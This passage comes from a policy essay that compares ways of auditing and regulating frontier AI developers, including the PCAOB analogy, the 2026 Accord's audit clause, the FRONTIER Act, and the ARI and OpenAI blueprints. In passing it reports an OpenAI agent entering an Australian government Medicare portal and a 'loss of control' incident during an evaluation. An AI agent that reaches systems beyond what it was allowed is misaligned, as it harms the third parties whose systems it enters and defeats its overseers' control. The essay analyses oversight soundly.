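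Several studies suggest that inspections improved audits. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those in countries whose governments refused to allow inspections. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in the client's controls. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after their auditors came under inspection, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

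Enron's collapse probably made every auditor more careful, so these studies are more convincing than a simple comparison of the years before and after 2002. But inspection hasn't made audits reliably good. In 2024 PCAOB inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits inspected, down from 46% in 2023. Inspectors choose riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

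Oversight also left companies with fewer auditors to choose from. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) counted more than 600 small auditors that left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but found that these had done poorer work than the ones that stayed, so companies mostly kept their best options. AI has so few specialist auditors that losing even five good ones would matter.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, a non-profit that would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also propose several tiers of accreditation with specialisms, since an expert in network security may know little about biological weapons. The main argument for waiting is that accreditation could entrench today's weak methods. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are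 changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Rules on conflicts of interest and record-keeping would stay useful for longer, so they could come first. An AI inspector would also have few agreed standards at first against which to judge an auditor, whereas PCAOB inspectors can work from accounting standards.

### Access, publication and failed audits

Auditors need enough access to tell when a company's claims are false. Brundage and colleagues list the kinds of access involved, which include model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Developers reasonably worry about theft, since each additional person with access to a model's weights gives spies another target. But auditors can answer most questions without a copy of the weights. They can design a test and watch the developer's staff run it on the developer's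 machines, or read sensitive files on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

Most proposals for publishing audits would give the full report to the board and sometimes a regulator, and give the public a summary of the scope, level of assurance and main conclusions. A company might be more candid with an auditor if nothing became public. But if audits are secret, customers can't use them to tell careful developers from careless ones, so careful developers gain less from paying for them.

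Reports should also expire. A conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within weeks if the developer changes the model or its tools. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions under which it is valid, and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. One commercial scheme for AI agents already includes tests every three months.

The consequences of a failed audit are harder to set. If a bad result automatically stopped a release worth billions of dollars, the auditor would come under strong pressure to pass the model. If it had no consequences, the company could ignore the findings. The EU's Digital Services Act takes a middle course. When one of the largest online platforms gets a yearly audit that isn't fully positive, it has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. It must publish the audit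 and its response within three months of receiving the audit. A rule for AI could add a duty to tell a regulator at once about the few findings that suggest immediate danger, and let the regulator decide whether to restrict the model.

### The Accord's external auditor

In November 2026, Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, welcomed outside assessment but criticised the Accord's audit clause for not defining who may carry out assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on the assessors' own work.

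Desai's article discloses that Schellman sells accredited AI audits of this kind. Schellman has already certified Anthropic, and stricter rules on qualifications would probably bring Schellman business and keep out some competitors. Desai is still right about the text, and the letter from the evaluators, who come from a different part of the field, asks for similar protections. Another auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market also protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't.

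The deadlines the White House published on 3 December settle little of this. Besides hiring the auditor, each company is to form an internal safety team and announce a plan for its technical controls by the end of the month. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will only "aim" to hold the board review by then. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

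A company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the criteria, and its board may review compliance before any audit is available. An auditor hired early could warn the company that a draft standard is too vague to check. But an auditor that helps write the standard will later have to judge its own work, which Desai gives as an example of a conflict of interest.

The auditor's task is also unclear. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls operate as intended. But according to the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the purpose of the internal team and the auditor is "to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model is continuous technical work, while assessing controls could involve only a few weeks of interviews and document checks once a year. A company could hire a firm suited to either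 job and say it had met the deadline.

The companies could settle most of these points without a new law by publishing the terms on which they hire their auditors. Those terms would identify the auditor and its other business with the company, and set out the audit's criteria, its scope, the auditor's access and a completion date. They would also specify who receives the report and whether the auditor may publish a summary without the company's approval. Publishing these terms would not reveal a trade secret or help an attacker. The White House has already published the deadlines, so it could ask for the terms as well.

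## Comparing the proposals for a federal standard

Several proposals would have Congress require outside audits of every large developer. Most would also require developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The proposals differ mainly on who decides whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, who can stop a dangerous release, and whether states may keep their own laws.

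### The argument for a federal standard

The argument for a published, auditable federal standard has five premises:

1. Rival developers need the same duties. Otherwise a careful company pays for precautions that its competitors skip.
2. Developers can plan a release only if they know the rules in advance.
3. The public has good reason to trust a safety claim only if someone independent has checked it and published the result.
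4. A court needs a written duty to enforce.
5. Officials who act without published criteria can favour some companies and punish others.

The conclusion is that Congress should pass such a standard.

Competition pushes companies to drop precautions. Anthropic named it as a reason for withdrawing its promise to pause, and Microsoft and Amazon have no duties under the Accord because they didn't sign it. A federal law would give every American developer the same duties, though it would do less about foreign ones. But officials could apply the same rule to every developer without making it public.

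Predictability is a better reason to publish the rules, because even companies that officials had briefed on the review framework weren't sure which models it covered. But a published law can be just as unpredictable if its main test is vague. A federal law would make government reviews more predictable, but it would add less to what developers know about safety frameworks, because they can already read the California and New York laws, which are nearly identical.

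Independent checks can earn trust, as federal inspection of financial auditors seems to have done. But people can also trust an unreliable check, like the clean review that Arthur Andersen got from a rival firm. An audit against a weak standard could reassure people without making them safer.

The premise about courts is only partly true, because California and a non-profit have both sued OpenAI under older, general laws. But they sued only after an attack, and they have to show that it falls under statutes on computer crime and unfair competition. If a law specifically required testing, a judge could order an overdue test before anyone was hurt.

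The events of 2026 most strongly support the premise about officials. The Commerce Department sent a letter that led Anthropic to shut off two models, without explaining the security concern in it, and a federal judge found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that consequences for developers shouldn't depend on "political whims". But a statute gives officials new powers as well as limits, so it protects developers only if the limits constrain officials in practice. The premise about officials is also the only one that strictly requires a federal law, because California can make a developer publish a framework but can't restrain the president.

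### The bills in Congress

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with four colleagues as a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The 269-page draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, it would also have required developers to prepare risk plans before releasing covered models, given CAISI a basis in statute and protected whistleblowers. Other parts dealt with fraud, AI literacy and research.

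Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed parts of the bill. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced its provisions on frontier models separately as H.R. 9925. The House referred H.R. 9925 to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in September.

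On 29 September, the day company leaders signed the Accord, opponents in the Senate blocked a separate bill for mandatory safety reviews. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as H.R. 9925 is called, sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the ones below it:

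- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report with each new frontier model, and report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened.
- **Large frontier developers** have also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. They must publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it, publish a redacted version of the audit, and register with the department.
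- **Very large frontier developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. They must also hire a federally licensed verifier, which assesses at least every six months whether their safeguards are good enough.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers and write minimum requirements for the frameworks. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day would count as a separate violation. In the earlier example, only a fine above $50 million would deter the developer from skipping tests, and the bill would allow one that large if the violation lasted 51 days. State attorneys general could sue as well as the U.S. Attorney General, so states could enforce the law even if a federal administration didn't want to.

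The minimum requirements could close the main gap in California's law, which is that developers can write weak frameworks. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), frameworks must conform to these requirements. But the section of the bill that imposes the duty and the fine doesn't mention them, so a developer could argue that ignoring them carries no penalty. The sponsors could fix this by adding a single clause.

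Verifiers judge whether a company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier estimates that a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 4% chance of causing a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $40 billion, so the model passes. At 6%, the expected harm rises to $60 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently measure these probabilities well enough to tell 4% from 6%, and many people would object to a 4% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster whatever the benefits.

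A failed assessment also has limited consequences. The developer must reply within 14 days, describing the actions it has taken or plans to take, and publish a redacted report. The bill sets fines for refusing access or misleading the Under Secretary, but none for inadequate safeguards. Officials can restrict the model only if the risk is also imminent.

The compute threshold may be the bill's most serious weakness. The Under Secretary can raise it by regulation but cannot lower it, although the bill directs officials to take more efficient training into account. As training methods improve, models trained with compute below the threshold may match today's frontier models. The bill would not cover them, and only Congress could extend it to them.

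The two financial tests also leave a gap, because a company must meet both. A start-up that has spent $5 billion of investors' money but sold almost nothing wouldn't count as large, so it would need neither a framework nor an auditor.

### How the FRONTIER Act would have applied in 2026

OpenAI could argue that California law didn't require it to report the Hugging Face attack, because nobody was hurt and the company was running an evaluation. The FRONTIER Act counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, and doesn't require injury or exempt evaluations. If the models were above the compute threshold, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack within 72 hours of learning about it. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and the report would have gone confidentially to the Commerce Department. Services Australia, the agency whose Medicare portal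 an OpenAI agent entered in June, would still have had no right to a warning.

The bill would also change how officials restrict a model. The Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order for an "imminent catastrophic risk", which is roughly a present or approaching risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The order would have to describe the circumstances that create the risk, the restrictions, and the conditions for lifting them. The letter that took Fable 5 offline included much less of this. The order against Fable might also not have met the bill's definition, because help with a cyber weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available", and Anthropic found that older models could write the same code.

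Fable was offline for 19 days, and Anthropic might still have waited that long to get it back, because the Secretary can issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days before making a full finding. The developer can ask the department for a hearing, but a court can review the order during that time only if the developer makes a constitutional claim. The department must publish final orders but only has to send provisional ones to Congress, so customers might never see the reasons for a short suspension.

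Another provision makes these orders the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It covers actions with the purpose or effect of limiting a model, so it could apply to an informal request like the one over GPT-5.6. An official could try to avoid the provision by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign militaries. A developer could sue over that, but companies that depend on the government have often preferred not to sue.

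### Blueprints from outside Congress

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* sets out a stricter plan than the FRONTIER Act. ARI's plan covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for five areas: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and models that escape control. Developers would advise on the standards but not write them. The regulator could change technical details, but no revision could reduce the margin of safety.

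Federal examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is adequate. Private verifiers could take over some of the compliance checks if enough good ones appear, but the government would always judge whether frameworks are adequate. Developers' fees would pass through a fund that the regulator runs, much as factories' fees did in the Gujarat experiment. The plan rules out legal immunity for verifiers whose work the public depends on, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let people sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct.

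Under ARI's plan, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. That protects developers much better than an order that lasts 45 days without ordinary court review. Officials would have to produce substantial evidence of severe harm very quickly, though the order would stay in force while the court decided. The plan would cost more public money than the others, because the government would have to hire people who can examine frontier models, and AI companies pay such people extremely well.

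OpenAI published its blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on 2 June. It would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block the release, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed a statutory deadline. The developer would publish the findings and its response. Outside auditors would check large developers every year, and assessors certified by CAISI would track how much AI was speeding up its own development.

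OpenAI's proposal would make evaluations compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. This condition is sensible, because a slow or incompetent evaluator would be worse than none. But CAISI had no permanent leader in November, so the condition could delay compulsory evaluations for years unless Congress also set a start date and funded the centre.

| Question | FRONTIER Act | ARI | OpenAI | The Accord |
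|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Publish and follow a framework; get audited; report incidents | Meet federal minimum standards; report incidents and AI research automation | Publish a framework; get audited; submit top models to CAISI | Set up controls, an oversight team, an auditor and a board committee |
| Publication | Frameworks, release reports, redacted audits | Frameworks, test results, regular risk reports | Frameworks, release reports, CAISI's findings | The commitments themselves |
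| Checker | A hired auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest | Federal examiners, perhaps with private verifiers later | CAISI, a hired auditor and certified assessors | An auditor the company hires |
| Consequence | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders | Penalties; emergency orders that need a court after 72 hours | "Enforceable consequences", with no amounts | No stated penalty |
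| Agency | A new Commerce under secretary | Commerce, or several agencies | CAISI | None |
| State law | Displaced on transparency, audits and incident reports | Stricter state laws survive | Displaced on frontier safety | Unaffected |

The leading developers don't all want the same law. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic and Google have published their own blueprints. Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI by supporting a statutory power to block unsafe releases and a compute threshold of 10^25 operations. In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), to test frontier models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026),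 OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google.

FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can expel them. It works because the law requires most brokers to join, and because the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules. A body for AI without those two features would be much weaker, since a developer that disliked a test result could leave.

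Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, compared this sort of arrangement with three others. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They were interested in protecting AI models from theft and misuse, so their conclusions don't cover every safety question. They describe four models:

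- **Government-enforced standards**, with inspections, graduated penalties and the power to suspend operations. They expect this to give the most security and the most compliance, at the highest cost to industry.
- **Authorisation for federal use**, which applies only to developers that want to sell to the government. Requirements can't be too strict, or developers will give up the business.
- **Industry certification**, which is voluntary to join but binding on members. Companies have little reason to join, though those that do may take rules they helped write more seriously.
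- **Self-regulation with government help**, such as shared intelligence about hackers. It costs industry least and gives the least security.

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. Mitch and colleagues don't recommend one model for every case, but they think a real prospect of catastrophe could justify the strictest. They also found that regimes work less well when the institution in charge, the requirements, the checking or the enforcement is weak. The Accord has no institution in charge and no enforcement. OpenAI's blueprint has a fairly good system of checks but leaves enforcement vague, and the FRONTIER Act depends on an office that doesn't exist yet.

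### The case for self-regulation

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has defended the Accord as a form of self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the Accord a positive step in many ways but accepted that it leaves questions unanswered.

A good argument for self-regulation is that nobody in Congress can say which tests will matter in two years. A statute written around today's tests would be hard to repeal, while companies can replace a bad standard at their next meeting. Companies also have a strong interest in avoiding a disaster, which could drive away their customers and bring much harsher laws. If they do cause harm, victims can sue and prosecutors can investigate under existing laws. On this view, Congress should wait until it sees a specific failure that those laws can't address.

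That failure arguably occurred in the summer of 2026. OpenAI reported most of its incidents months late, and no federal law set a deadline. The chemical industry's record on pollution is also discouraging. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the Accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

Defenders of self-regulation are right that statutes shouldn't contain detailed tests, but the main proposals mostly leave those to regulators, auditors or the developers' own frameworks. A duty to report a loss of control within 72 hours is unlikely to become outdated soon.

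### Large firms and competition with China

Critics of regulation also fear that fixed rules protect established companies. Large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than new competitors can, and the methods that suit large companies may become compulsory for everyone. RAND researchers list barriers for small firms among the risks of strict requirements.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reply that it covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, as Representative Scott Franklin put it in a press release from Rep. Obernolte's office. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year, or $60 million over three years. A company must spend $1 billion in that time to count as large and $10 billion to count as very large, so compliance would equal 6% of spending at the first threshold and 0.6% at the second. The smaller company's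 share is ten times as high, but probably not high enough to keep it out of the market.

A shortage of verifiers could be a bigger problem. If only three or four organisations get licences, they may serve Google and OpenAI first and leave a new entrant waiting. Under the bill, the duty begins a year after officials license the first verifier that can take on the work. The bill also requires a yearly report on competition among verifiers, but neither provision guarantees enough verifiers.

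The worry about China is that American rules bind only American developers in practice. A Chinese company doesn't need American approval to release a model's weights online for anyone to download. If rules slow American companies, users may switch to models that no American has tested, and the United States could lose both its lead and its influence over safety.

A rule that repeatedly stopped training would do much more damage than one that delayed releases. Suppose a review makes every American model come out a month late, while the developer keeps working on the next one. American releases then stay one month behind where they would have been. If the rule instead stopped training for a month each time, the delays would add up. The FRONTIER Act requires no approval before release, and developers may publish their reports on release day. Its emergency orders can stop development, but only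 for an imminent catastrophic risk.

Even without a law, officials delayed both Fable and GPT-5.6 in June, and neither company could have predicted it. OpenAI's blueprint would also partly address untested foreign models by barring federal agencies from using any frontier model, foreign or domestic, that hasn't had a recognised safety evaluation.

### When a federal law displaces state law

Some people who want regulation would rather have no federal law than a weak one that displaces state laws. They argue that states have passed real laws while Congress has passed none, so such a law would remove both the existing protections and the most likely source of better ones. Legislators might also consider the matter settled and not return to it for many years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed,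 but judged it harmful overall because it displaced so many state laws.

ARI therefore opposes any preemption unless the federal law has mandatory standards, independent checks and a clear procedure for restricting dangerous models. Even then, states could set stricter requirements, and complying with federal law would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and was at least as protective.

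Supporters of preemption answer that frontier models are the same in every state, so fifty sets of rules would add cost without adding safety. OpenAI proposes "reverse federalism", in which states try out ideas first, then Congress adopts the ones that work and replaces the state versions. The three existing frontier laws are similar enough to make this plausible, but that similarity also weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, because developers can largely comply with all three in the same way.

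The June draft would have left generally applicable laws in place, including many on chatbots, but could have displaced the three frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. The FRONTIER Act is narrower, covering only transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. States could still protect children and enforce general consumer law, so California's unfair-competition case against OpenAI would probably survive. But the FRONTIER Act's preemption has no end date, while the June draft's would have ended after three years.

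As written, the FRONTIER Act is stronger than the Californian and New York laws it would replace, because it adds compulsory audits, daily fines and a power to restrict models. Bullock's verdict on the June draft therefore doesn't automatically apply to it. The larger risk is a gap in enforcement. Nothing in the bill delays preemption, but large developers get a year before they need a framework, and the incident-reporting system could take 180 days to set up. California could lose its power to enforce its own framework law months before a federal one replaced it, and the gap would last longer if the Commerce Department missed its deadlines.

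It is also unclear whether the bill would override existing state laws, because it forbids states to impose "new" obligations. The sponsors' summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, but California could argue that a law in force since January 2026 isn't new. Congress could resolve both uncertainties by letting each state law continue until the matching federal duty takes effect. That would also give developers a reason to want the federal rules finished on time.

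### Polls and the next Congress

Americans have told pollsters for years that they want AI rules, though the best national surveys don't include a direct question about whether those rules should be binding or voluntary. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,400 adults, 58% were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% were more concerned that it would go too far.

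In spring 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 adults whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. They preferred the rules by 80% to 9%. The question combined safety with data security, which is popular in its own right, so it may overstate support for duties like those in the FRONTIER Act. Both surveys predate the incidents and the Accord of 2026. Some people who want "rules" might be satisfied with a promise signed at the White House, and neither survey shows how many would be.

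Support in polls may not be enough to pass a law. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects members elected in November to want heavier regulation, but notes that any bill must survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. He sees that as a chance for a modest bill. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Senators passed that threshold on an AI issue in July 2025, when they voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But they were protecting state laws, and the FRONTIER Act would displace some of those laws.
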